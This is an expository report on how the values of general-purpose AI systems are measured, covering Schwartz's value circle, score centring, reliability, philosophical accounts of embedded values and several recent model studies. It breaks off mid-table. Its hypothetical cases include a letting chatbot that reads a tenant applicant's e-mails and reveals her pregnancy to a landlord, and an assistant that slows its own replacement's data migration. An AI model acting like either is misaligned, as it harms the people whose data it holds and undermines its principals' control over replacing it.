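# Measuring the values embedded in general-purpose AI systems across several dimensions

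## What a test of an AI system's values measures

A test of an AI system's values is a set of questions, dilemmas or tasks, called items, from which researchers infer what the system puts first when two good things conflict. The result is usually a profile, with a separate score for each value the testers chose to measure, such as security, benevolence or self-direction. Each of these values is called a dimension. Psychologists developed most of this method to study people, decades before researchers applied it to AI systems.

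The European Commission quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however its provider puts it on the market. A spam filter can be judged by how well it does its one task, which is to block junk and let ordinary mail through. A chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single task to judge it by. It may draft a eulogy, repair a spreadsheet, or advise a woman on whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill. That last question has no single correct answer. One reply may begin with her career and another with her father, and both may be accurate and kind while ranking independence and family duty differently.

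A test of an AI system's values measures the whole system, not the model alone. Any reply depends on the model (the trained network), the instructions that a developer or business customer places ahead of the user's words, and the harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and so makes it an agent. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. According to the European Commission, an AI agent typically contains at least a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, which makes it a system. An airline's help desk and a law firm's research agent may run on the same model, but the airline's instructions may forbid any mention of rival fares, and the law firm's harness may let its agent send e-mail. To attribute a result to the model, a tester has to change the instructions and the harness and see which parts of the value profile stay the same.

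### What counts as a value

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Shalom Schwartz (2003) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He also argues that values are tied to emotion, so people who value independence get angry when it is threatened. There is no agreed way to test for this emotion in a machine. The working definition for AI systems therefore includes only what an observer can check, and defines a value as a priority that holds across situations and guides an agent's choices when desirable goals conflict. It leaves open whether machines hold values in the way people do.

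A preference is narrower than a value. It is a leaning towards one option over another in a given choice, and the same preference can come from quite different values. Schwartz gives the example of a survey question about the most important goals for one's country. Someone who picks freedom of speech probably cares about tolerance and open debate, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government might pick it too. Wording tied to current events is another problem. Schwartz reports that when researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in a well-known four-item scale of materialist values, the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially, though their deep priorities presumably had not. Whether the number rose or fell depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time.

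Norms are rules that a group expects its members to follow in particular kinds of situation, such as not using phones at the dinner table or not accepting gifts from suppliers. Groups can also have values, as Oyserman notes in *Values* (2015), and their norms often express those values. But one norm may serve several values. A system that refuses to write a reference letter for a stranger may be following a rule about honesty or one about its maker's legal exposure, and a tester cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

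Values are easy to confuse with traits and abilities because the same words often describe them. "Ambition", for example, can mean something a person prizes or something a person is like. Schwartz points out in *Basic Human Values* that people who value creativity are not necessarily creative, and that people who conform do not necessarily value conformity. Knowing about a value is also different from holding it. A language model may define benevolence, recognise it in a short story and explain how a Confucian and a utilitarian would each describe it, but this doesn't show that the model favours benevolence when it conflicts with other goals. A rough way to tell whether a test item measures knowledge or values is to check whether it has a correct answer. "Which of these replies shows most respect for tradition?" has one, so it tests recognition. A question like "Should the family sell the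 old house?" has no correct answer, and a consistent pattern in the replies to many such questions is some evidence of a priority.

### Ten values on a circle

A profile needs a list of dimensions, and psychologists have proposed several such lists. Schwartz derived his from three universal requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. The table gives his ten basic values, with the narrower values into which he and his co-workers later split them.

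| Basic value | Central goal | Narrower values in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
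| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break expectations | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to one | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

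The ten values form a circle, roughly in the order of the table, with the last, universalism, next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one act can often serve both. Achievement sits beside power, for example, because a person who seeks success also tends to gain standing over others. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Pursuing one's own success is likely to get in the way of helping people who need help, and seeking novelty undermines old customs. Schwartz summarises the circle with two axes. One sets self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). The other sets openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022) adds that people do pursue opposed values, but not in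 a single act.

The circle also implies that a behaviour's correlations with the values should fall steadily in both directions around it, from the value the behaviour correlates with most to the one it correlates with least. Schwartz found the circular structure in samples from 67 countries. Researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought he had missed, and these behaved like members of the existing ten values. He concedes that nobody can prove such a list complete, and that he does not know whether the theory holds for isolated tribal groups with little exposure to cities, mass media and markets.

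The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz remarked early on that values shade into one another, like colours, and that his divisions between them were arbitrary. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) returns to this remark and lists 19 values instead of his original ten. Seventeen come from the old values, and the other two are humility and face, which means keeping one's public image and avoiding humiliation. The finer division can change what a result means. For example, a single "security" score would have hidden a finding from a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany, in which concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm but concern for one's own safety did not.

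Schwartz and colleagues tested 6,059 people in ten countries and could statistically distinguish the 19 values. However, they used convenience samples, and almost two thirds of the participants were students. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a revised questionnaire to 9,590 people in China, aged 11 to 60, and again found all 19 values (*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*).

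### From portraits to a profile

The older Schwartz Value Survey asks people about their values directly. Respondents rate more than fifty named values, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. People with little schooling found this hard, so Schwartz devised the more concrete Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item briefly describes a person with a certain aim, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The questionnaire never mentions values. Someone who identifies with people who want to be rich, but not with people who want justice for strangers, reveals something about how much they value power and universalism without having to judge either word. The score for each value is the average rating of its portraits.

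Small choices of wording affect how people answer values questionnaires. Schwartz had respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, because he expected the second order to bring to mind many facts about themselves unrelated to the aim described. The older portraits had two sentences each, so someone who likes new ideas but does things in the usual way had no good answer to choose. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version for the European Social Survey, which has 20 items, nearly all one sentence long, such as "It is important to this person to develop their own opinions." In test interviews, some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they are now, so the team added the word "now" to the introduction.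 Whether such questionnaires suit AI systems at all is a separate question.

Raw ratings must be adjusted before they show priorities, because some people rate everything highly and others stay near the middle of the scale. The following example uses two respondents and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three values.

| | Self-direction | Security | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent, raw | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.33 |
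| First respondent, centred | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Second respondent, raw | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Second respondent, centred | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

In the raw ratings, the first respondent seems to care more about power (5) than the second does about self-direction (4). Centring subtracts each person's mean rating from each of their ratings, which makes the two profiles identical, with self-direction first by the same margin. Schwartz makes this correction because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so a test should measure each value's relative importance. Centring preserves the spread of a person's ratings. A third respondent with ratings of 6, 3 and 3 has a mean of 4 and a centred profile of +2, −1, −1, which has the same order but shows a much stronger preference for self-direction.

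Centring discards the overall level of a respondent's scores. A respondent who ticks 6 throughout and one who ticks 1 throughout both come out as a row of zeros, and because centred scores always add up to zero, nobody can score high on everything. This is harmless if the level only reflects a habit of ticking high or low boxes, but it loses information if one respondent really does care more about everything. Borg and Bardi discuss whether researchers should centre at all, and note that Schwartz recommends raw scores for one technique, which maps how closely the items relate to one another. For AI systems, the choice depends on whether the tester wants to measure adherence (how strongly behaviour conforms to one value scored on its own), which requires the level, or priority (which of two conflicting values comes first), which requires only the differences between scores.

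### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended concept. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, a respondent who always ticks the third box, whatever the question, gets the same score each time, but that score doesn't measure the intended concept.

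Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, measures how closely answers to the items for a single value agree, with 1 being perfect agreement. Among Israeli students who took the portrait questionnaire, Schwartz found an alpha of 0.64 for security, 0.50 for power and only 0.37 for tradition. These figures are low partly because he deliberately chose varied items to cover the full breadth of each value, and answers to varied items agree less. Near-copies of one question would have raised alpha but measured only a small part of the value. The 19-value version addresses this by defining each value more narrowly and giving it three similar items.

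To check validity, Schwartz compared the same students' scores on his two questionnaires. The two measures of security correlated at 0.67 and the two of power at 0.60. Power on one correlated at −0.43 with universalism on the other, as expected for opposing values. The two measures of conformity correlated at only 0.44, and conformity correlated at 0.32 with security, so the test distinguished these two similar values less clearly.

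Two questionnaires can agree even if both record only lip service. Schwartz raises this worry and answers it with evidence from behaviour. In one experiment, 90 participants who had filled in the value survey divided money with an unseen partner from their group. The cooperative choice meant giving up a little of their own possible gain so that the partner got the most. Cooperation correlated at 0.38 with benevolence and at −0.37 with power. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87 per cent cooperated, against 35 to 43 per cent in the other groups, including the people who rated both high. Rating benevolence high therefore predicted cooperation only among people who did not also rate power high. The ratings are stated values, which a respondent reports in words, and the division of money reveals enacted values, which an observer infers from what somebody does. The two were related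 only loosely in this small sample, where a correlation of 0.38 accounts for about a seventh of the variation in behaviour.

### Own values and social values

Schwartz also divides his circle of ten values by whose interests are at stake. Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction mainly regulate how people pursue their own interests. The other five mainly regulate how people relate to others, though security and universalism are near the border between the two groups. Research on AI systems needs a similar division, but the half about pursuing one's own interests looks different for a program.

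Own values are priorities that concern the system itself, such as its continuation, integrity, autonomy, resources and curiosity. Suppose a small firm asks its AI assistant to move all its records to a rival product that will replace the assistant. If the assistant does this more slowly or carelessly than it moves records between two other programs, that is only a hint that it favours its own continuation, because an awkward file format could also be the cause. Social values are priorities that concern others: their welfare, fair treatment, shared norms and the good of a group. For example, an assistant planning the Christmas shifts for a hospital ward can give the day off to parents of small children, to the nurse who worked the last two Christmases, or to whoever asked first, and each choice reflects a different priority.

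The same name can refer to a social value or an own value. For example, a system gives weight to autonomy as a social value when it protects a user's freedom to decide, and as an own value when it resists limits on its own freedom of action.

In ordinary English, "own values" can also mean the values someone really holds, as opposed to those they recite or act out. From here on, this report does not use the phrase in that sense. A system's concern for fair rotas is therefore a social value, however strongly the system holds it, and a wish to avoid replacement is an own value even if the system is only playing a part.

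## When an AI system can be said to embed a value

Suppose a letting agency runs a chatbot that answers tenants' questions and helps landlords fill empty flats. When tenants ask about privacy, it tells them that a landlord should learn no more about them than the tenancy requires. The agency scores the chatbot on how fast it fills flats. A landlord says he will sign once he knows whether an applicant is pregnant, and the chatbot finds the answer in her e-mails and tells him.

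An embedded value is a value that a system's design, training or behaviour favours, whether or not anyone intended it. The parts of this broad definition conflict in the letting case, where the chatbot speaks in favour of privacy but acts against it, and its developers may have wanted either or neither. Researchers disagree about which of these facts determines what the system values. The disagreement matters for measurement because testers would need to examine something different under each answer.

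### Values that designers build in

In 2020, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguished between intended, realised and embodied values. Intended values are the ones designers want a system to serve, and realised values are the ones it actually serves in operation. An embodied value must be both intended by the designers and realised when people use the system properly.

Van de Poel holds that neither intention nor outcome alone is enough for a system to embed a value. Good intentions do not make up for a product that fails, and one fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car has an unsafe design, because misuse or freak conditions may have caused it. In both cases the reason for praise or blame lies outside the system. He compares this to promising a vase to a friend. The promise gives you a reason to guard the vase from thieves, but that reason has nothing to do with the vase's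 own qualities.

An artefact embodies a value when its designers meant it to promote that value, its use does promote it, and it does so because of how they designed it. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers build dikes to protect people from floods, and the dikes do so. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody the value its makers intended, because it doesn't improve patients' lives. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that disvalue because nobody designed it for killing.

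Van de Poel applies the same test to institutions, by which he means rules that people follow. The Dutch rule that people drive on the right embodies traffic safety because lawmakers wrote it for safety and the roads are safer when drivers obey it. A rule that people ignore can still embody a value, because the test concerns what happens when the relevant people follow the rule.

AI systems contain artefacts, people and institutions, as well as artificial agents and the coded rules that govern them. Hardly anyone designs such a system as a whole, so van de Poel relaxes the first condition. The system embodies a value if it promotes that value because of components that somebody designed for that value. The letting system could embody privacy through a single filter that stops the chatbot from reading applicants' e-mails, even if nobody designed the chatbot for privacy.

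The account fits trained models less well. Perhaps no developer wanted the chatbot to disclose anything, and it learned to do so because disclosure helped fill flats. Van de Poel holds that agents that learn their values from their surroundings start with none embodied and may pick up bad ones as well as good. They can also adapt until they no longer promote a value that designers gave them, and so lose it. Such cases are unlikely to be rare. Van de Poel notes in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that self-learning makes AI systems harder to control and more prone to unintended consequences than older technology.

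His own test case is a recommender system whose makers wanted to serve customers but which steadily shuts them into filter bubbles. On his account, the system does not embody disrespect or untruth, and he concedes that this may look like a mistake. He answers that once a harm keeps recurring, designers have a duty to redesign the system, and that if they leave it alone, it fails to embody the opposite, positive value. Likewise, the letting chatbot would not embody contempt for privacy. If its developers told it to protect applicants' privacy, it fails to embody a value they intended. To establish this, a tester would need the developers' instructions and design documents as well as records of ordinary use. If the chatbot did keep secrets, the tester would also have to remove the privacy instruction and check that disclosures rose, to show that the design made the difference.

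*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) reports that the philosophers Klenk and Tollon think requiring intention goes too far. They argue that a technology is not neutral if its design makes a valued outcome likely, whatever its makers intended. Van de Poel defends the requirement with the example of a bread knife, which can be used for murder. Without intention, he says, artefacts would embody every use that anyone finds for them. This works against counting every possible use, but a critic need only count what happens regularly in ordinary use, which would include the recommender and exclude the knife's use for murder. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes the related idea of an affordance, a response that an object's features make natural for its users. A chair affords sitting because of both its shape and the human body, and saying so does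 not ascribe intentions to the chair.

Dropping the requirement of intention also has a practical advantage, since outsiders can observe what a chatbot does far more easily than what its developers wanted. For this reason, the broad definition of an embedded value does not require intention, in agreement with the critics.

### A stable disposition to choose

If intention is not required, it is natural to look for a system's values in its choices. Swoboda and Lauwaert start from the premise that people's values rank their options and move them to choose the top one. It therefore makes little sense to value saving time and then cook a laborious risotto instead of making a sandwich. The philosopher Joseph Pitt used the same premise to argue that technology is neutral, because a bridge doesn't make decisions. Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that artificial agents do. If an agent contains a model that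 ranks options by their honesty, and this makes it reliably choose the honest one, then honesty is among its values.

The inner ranking matters to Swoboda and Lauwaert. A cash machine displays every customer's true balance, but only because its makers programmed it to, and it has no representation of honesty to apply to anything else. Swoboda and Lauwaert take no position on whether designers must intend the ranking. On a purely dispositional account, a value is a stable disposition to choose one kind of good over another, and designers need not intend the ranking.

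On this account, the letting chatbot's value is whatever ranking explains its choices, and its kind words about privacy are weak evidence because it gives up nothing by saying them. One disclosure does not reveal the ranking, since the same act can serve different values. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, note that people also make short-term compromises without giving up their values. Their hypothetical example is an employee who prizes transparency but withholds something from a client during negotiations because a manager asks. The chatbot may likewise have disclosed the pregnancy to close the deal, to obey the landlord, or because it wrongly took the applicant to have consented. A tester has to change one thing at a time (the reward, the person asking, the sensitivity of the information, or the applicant's consent) and see which change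 stops the disclosures.

All this assumes that the choices are consistent, and there is evidence that they often are not. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements describing various outcomes and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, changing one desirable or undesirable property step by step. A ladder about a forest, for instance, might run from a vague promise of protection to a permanent ban on logging. They kept 100 ladders whose order a separate model had confirmed. Models then chose between each version and 30 fixed statements from neighbouring categories, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should choose a better-protected forest over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a less-protected one.

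Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of the resulting curves rose or stayed level at each step from the bottom rung to the top. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1 per cent when it reasoned before answering, while GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 41.3 per cent. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one about 97 per cent of the time. They were less consistent when they had to weigh the rungs against something else, which is the kind of choice a value is supposed to guide.

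A defender of dispositions can answer that the standard is severe. A model fails if it chooses the fourth rung 50 per cent of the time and the fifth 48 per cent, even if it gets every other step right. Ajayi and colleagues also ran a looser test, using the rungs to predict choices they had held back. The predictions scored 91.8 per cent, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 66.4 when the researchers shuffled the rungs. So the models had real leanings, but these were not reliable enough to predict close choices.

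The leanings were also more stable on some subjects than on others. Without reasoning, 68 per cent of curves about life and species kept their order, but only 38 per cent of those about personal freedom did. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the less stable subjects are those on which the training text contains conflicting views. A system can have a firm priority on one dimension and hardly any on another, so a tester should check stability for each dimension before entering a score in a profile.

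### A part the model plays

The role-play account holds that a language model has no values of its own and that any praise of privacy in its output, for example, is part of a role. The account has three premises. The first is that training teaches a model to play characters. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and it learns to continue text in the voice of many different characters. Further training, on the account that *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant", whose goals, beliefs and values suit the job of answering users. The second premise is that the right words in a prompt can call up other characters. The third is that values belong to the character and not to whatever plays it. Ajayi and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Murray Shanahan and co-authors, who in 2023 described a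 language model as a superposition of possible characters with no single stable identity.

The letting chatbot would then be playing two parts, a considerate adviser for tenants and an eager agent for landlords, and neither would reveal what it "really" values. To check this, a tester has to vary the role. She could tell the chatbot to act as a privacy officer or a ruthless salesman, or give it no role, and have the same landlord ask the same question each time. The account is right about this priority if the disclosures come and go with the role, and wrong if they persist under every role.

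Ajayi and colleagues cite several experiments suggesting that personas are more than a mask, because they correspond to stable representations inside the model that connect different aspects of its behaviour. A persona's priorities also have practical consequences, even if the model is only acting. If nearly every landlord deals with the same eager agent, those priorities determine what happens to applicants' secrets, and a pregnant woman could lose a flat as a result.

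A defender can reply that a value should at least survive a change of instructions, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) requires. The paper accepts that values can be taught from outside, as human values are, but argues that they must become stable constraints on how an agent represents reasons and consequences, not just stable patterns of output.

Swoboda and Lauwaert attribute embedded values more readily. Part of their evidence comes from a benchmark of 134 text adventures, in which researchers prompted a GPT-4 agent to play as a good and moral person. The prompted agent behaved better than the unprompted one in every category of wrongdoing except deception, where it was marginally worse. Swoboda and Lauwaert count this as a case of embedded moral values, but another paragraph of instructions could presumably have undone the improvement. Much of the dispute disappears once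 it is clear whether the claim is about the model alone or the model and prompt together. The combined system prioritized moral behavior while the prompt was present, but the model alone may not have.

### What 106 models answered

Researchers can measure how much of a model's value profile stays the same when the situation changes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this on an unusually large scale. It defines a model's values as a latent, stable structure of preferences that appears in its subjective judgements across contexts, a version of the dispositional account. The researchers took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll that covers religion, politics, economics and social life, and placed each in 625 situations. The situations combined economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, each at five levels.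 The researchers put the questions to 23 closed and 83 open models. They report a total of about 31.8 million queries, which is twice what 106 models would produce at the stated 150,000 queries each.

To turn answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values, the researchers marked each question +1, −1 or 0 for each value, according to whether it counted towards that value, against it, or not at all. The formula for a model's profile is

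v = Σ<sub>q</sub> w<sub>q</sub> ⊙ Σ<sub>a</sub> P(a | q) φ(a)

where P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, φ(a) converts that answer into scores on the ten values, w<sub>q</sub> holds the question's ten marks, and ⊙ means that each score is multiplied by its own mark. Take a question that counts towards tradition and has three answers worth 0, 0.5 and 1. A model that chooses them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 adds 0.65 to its tradition score. Had the question counted against tradition, the same answers would have subtracted 0.65. Zhang and colleagues placed about 95,000 human respondents on the same ten dimensions for comparison.

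Zhang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that models have values. The first comes from a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted emojis, answering each query five times. The models gave inconsistent answers to more than half the queries, yet they were far more consistent than accurate. Zhang and colleagues infer that the answers vary around a stable centre, which they call the model's value. This is weak evidence, because the emoji task has correct answers and a model that keeps giving the same wrong one may simply be bad at the task.

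The survey answers are better evidence. Of the 22 models in the main results table, 20 were further from the human average than the study's benchmark for people (0.527). Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest, at 1.505. Eleven of 21 representative models also varied less in their answers than the least varied national group of people. The researchers had sorted the human respondents into five types. Nine of the 12 models they class as closed, but only one of the ten open models, came closest to the rarest type, which accounts for about a tenth of people and is high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

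The dispositional account predicts clusters this tight across so many situations. The clusters' position is less certain than their existence, because it depends on how the researchers marked the 242 questions, and a shared habit of giving agreeable answers could push many models in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues concede that scales made for people may miss features specific to machines. The figures also don't support their claim that more capable models settle into tighter clusters. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most scattered answers in the table, with spreads of 0.480 and 0.453, while GPT-4.1-mini had one of the smallest spreads, at 0.065.

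The same study supports the role-play account. Changing the situation easily shifted the scores for power, stimulation and hedonism but hardly affected those for universalism and benevolence. The researchers also deliberately tried to shift the ten value scores of two small models, Llama 3.2 (3B) and Qwen2.5 (7B). In a check on a second dataset, a prompt alone moved 17 of the 20 scores past the researchers' threshold. The exceptions were tradition in both models and security in Llama. Most of the values in these two profiles therefore behaved like features of a role that a prompt can change, while a few behaved like dispositions, so the role-play account may fit some of a model's values and not others.

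Survey questions would not expose the letting chatbot. It could score well on every item about privacy, because the questions give it no confidential information to protect and no flats to let. Exposing it requires a task in which disclosing private information helps it succeed, and tests of enacted values include such tasks.

### Values in the loop between model, users and society

In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) rejects the assumption, shared by the accounts that look to choices or roles, that there is something in the model to find, even if only a cast of characters. One of her premises is that a prompt is an intervention and not a neutral observation. In 2022, for example, Google's LaMDA gave different answers to nearly equivalent questions about family, depending on whether they included the word "important", "not important" or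 "unimportant". Another premise is that people and institutions respond to what models produce in ways that shape what the models produce next. Johnson concludes that values arise in what she calls Machine–Society–Human (MaSH) Loops, in which models, people and institutions make meaning and values together. She wants evaluators to describe the spread of a model's answers and show whose values they express, as her World Values Benchmark does, instead of issuing one verdict.

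Van de Poel also treats an AI system as a mixture of people, rules and machines, but in his account somebody has to put the value there, whereas a feedback loop can produce a value that nobody put there. Suppose the agency sets a target for filling flats. Landlords discover that the chatbot answers personal questions about tenants, so they ask more of them. Tenants grow wary and tell it less, and the managers, who see only that flats are filling, raise the target. By then the system as a whole ranks lettings above privacy, although the chatbot still tells every tenant who asks that privacy is important. To observe this, a tester would have to follow the agency for months, with access to its targets, its changes to the chatbot's instructions, landlords' questions and tenants' complaints.

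When a value is attributed to so many parties, the agency can blame the model, the developer can blame the agency, and a buyer can't tell which of two models is safer with personal data. It seems the buyer could find out by replacing the model while keeping the targets, instructions and landlords' questions the same. If the new model refuses where the old one disclosed, the difference must come from the model.

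A defender of the loop account can accept that result and still deny that it holds anywhere else. The two models' order might reverse under another agency's targets, or with landlords who ask more cleverly. A tester can find out by repeating the swap under several arrangements. If one model keeps more secrets in all of them, it makes sense to attribute the priority to the model itself. If the order changes from one arrangement to another, a privacy score for the model alone would mislead the buyer, and the tester should report a score for each arrangement instead.

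## Which dimensions to measure

The choice of dimensions limits what a test can find. The letting chatbot can get a privacy score only if someone chose to measure privacy. Schwartz's ten basic values don't include privacy, so a tester who used them would have to classify the leak of a tenant's pregnancy under benevolence, security or conformity, and each choice would produce a different profile.

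A good set of dimensions covers the priorities that matter for the systems being tested. The dimensions are also separable, so a system can score high on one and low on another. If two scores always rise and fall together, the second adds no information. Each dimension must also mean the same thing for every system compared, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. For example, two models could get equal scores for caution despite having different priorities, if one warns people off risky investments and the other refuses medical questions.

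Adding dimensions improves coverage but tends to reduce separability, since each new dimension is more likely to overlap with one already on the list. Test makers have handled this tradeoff very differently. The Tong test arranges values in five levels, whereas Agent-ValueBench draws on 28 value systems.

### Schemes borrowed from people

The quickest way to get a list of dimensions is to take one from psychology, usually Schwartz's circle. Another option is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. It traces moral judgement to five innate psychological systems: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, people who condemn a soldier for deserting his comrades are responding to loyalty, while people appalled by a harmless picnic on a grave are responding to sanctity. Researchers have used the theory to explain moral and political divisions,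 and some versions add liberty as a sixth foundation. Because it covers only moral judgement, it leaves out ambition, curiosity and pleasure, which Schwartz's circle includes.

A borrowed set of dimensions has years of research behind it and can be used to measure both people and AI systems, which let Zhang and colleagues compare models with survey respondents.

A list of values made for people may measure the wrong things in machines. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, illustrate this with a model's reply that denies any interest in sanctity and names accuracy, objectivity and respect instead. They also scored GPT-4, Mistral Large and a Llama 2 chat model on both human schemes, and concluded that sanctity, loyalty, hedonism and tradition have little relevance to language models. But a low score does not make a dimension irrelevant. A family asking a model for advice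 on a funeral might want to know that it gives tradition almost no weight.

### How factor analysis finds dimensions

Researchers can also derive dimensions from the answers themselves. The usual method is factor analysis, which finds groups of values whose scores rise and fall together across respondents. The invented table below gives the correlations between four values in a large group of respondents.

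| | Kindness | Fairness | Daring | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairness | 0.72 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Daring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Novelty | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |

The simplest version, principal component analysis, replaces the four scores with weighted sums called components. The weights make the first component capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible, and each later component capture as much of the rest as possible. Each value contributes one unit of variation, for a total of four. The first component combines kindness and fairness and captures 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 units, or 43 per cent. The second combines daring and novelty and captures 1 + 0.56 = 1.56 units, or 39 per cent. The other two capture only 0.44 and 0.28 units. A plot of these four numbers, called a scree plot, drops sharply after the second, so a researcher would keep two dimensions.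 A value's correlation with a component is called its loading, which here is 0.93 for kindness and fairness on the first component and 0.88 for daring and novelty on the second. Factor analysis in the strict sense starts from the same table but sets aside the variation unique to each value.

The arithmetic groups the values, but a researcher still has to name the groups, for example by deciding whether kindness and fairness together amount to benevolence or to mere agreeableness. The method also can't identify a value missing from the table. If every model gave honesty the same high score, honesty would drop out of the analysis, because a score that never varies cannot correlate with anything.

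Factor analysis can also show when questionnaires borrowed from human psychology fail to distinguish what they were designed to distinguish. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 language models 45 human questionnaires covering values, personality, emotion, thinking style and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation and the second for 12.0 per cent. Although psychologists had designed the questionnaires to measure quite different things, 32 of the 45 scores had a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, with the first component.

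To interpret the component, the team had three psychology interns rate 300 of the items. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. Models also disagreed less with each other on items about topics such as imagery, inner speech and empathy when prompted to answer as a typical human. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore interpret the component, which they call the Pinocchio dimension, partly as a readiness to claim experiences. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on it and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.34. Two such models could get different empathy scores merely because one denies having feelings, in which case the empathy scale would not measure the same thing in both.

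This reading is only partial, because the six properties the interns rated explained 22.1 per cent of the variation in how items related to the component. Reducing each questionnaire to one score also discards the differences within it, which may make the answers look more one-dimensional than they are.

### From lists of words to three dimensions

Biedma and colleagues wanted to build a scheme from scratch for language models. They relied on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that whatever matters to a group ends up as a word in its language. Psychologists had long used this hypothesis to derive personality traits from dictionaries, but Biedma and colleagues got their words by prompting the models.

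They ran more than 30 models under various settings for how randomly a model picks its next word, which gave 525 "respondents". Each answered 15 versions of one question, such as "Give me words that describe your set of values." The answers yielded 43,884 words, 197 of them distinct. A factor analysis then grouped words that tended to turn up in the same answers, as accuracy and efficiency might. To refine the groups by meaning, the researchers converted each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts words of similar meaning close together, then ran a clustering program on the embeddings and had GPT-4 name the clusters.

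Three dimensions emerged, each with two parts. Competence covers the model's own abilities (accuracy, knowledge) and its usefulness to users (helpfulness, informativeness). Character has a social part (friendliness, empathy) and an idealistic part (altruism, freedom). Integrity has a professional part (confidentiality, explainability) and an ethical part (justice, lack of bias).

Models trained only to predict text used a wider vocabulary than the chat models. Their 183 respondents produced 564 distinct words, including family, religion and money, from a smaller total of 11,652. These words fell into four groups resembling the poles of Schwartz's two axes. The chat models' narrower vocabulary therefore probably comes from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

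It is less clear whether this training changed the models' priorities, because a chat model asked to list its values may just repeat its developer's description of a good assistant. Biedma and colleagues also conclude that models' values, unlike people's, do not inherently conflict. Their task was very unlikely to reveal a conflict, because a model could list both accuracy and kindness without having to choose between them.

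### From advice to five factors

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the lexical hypothesis but used a five-step procedure to look for values mainly in the answers models give to users.

1. A language model breaks a large body of model-written text into short statements that express a value. Handing found money to a police officer is one of their examples.
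2. Another model names the values behind each statement, in this case honesty and altruism. Together with the words that Biedma and colleagues had collected, this gave 1,183 distinct values.
3. The researchers filter out near-duplicates, keeping whichever word is more frequent, and 123 values remain.
4. They generate one advice question for each value and put all 123 questions to 693 subjects. These are 33 models, each under 21 different instructions, 20 of which steer it towards a particular value. A model then scores how far the answers support or oppose each of the 123 values.
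5. They correlate these scores across the subjects and run a principal component analysis. The scree plot bends at the fifth or sixth component, and they keep five.

After they removed values with unclear loadings, 92 were left.

| Factor | Highest loadings | Number of values | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
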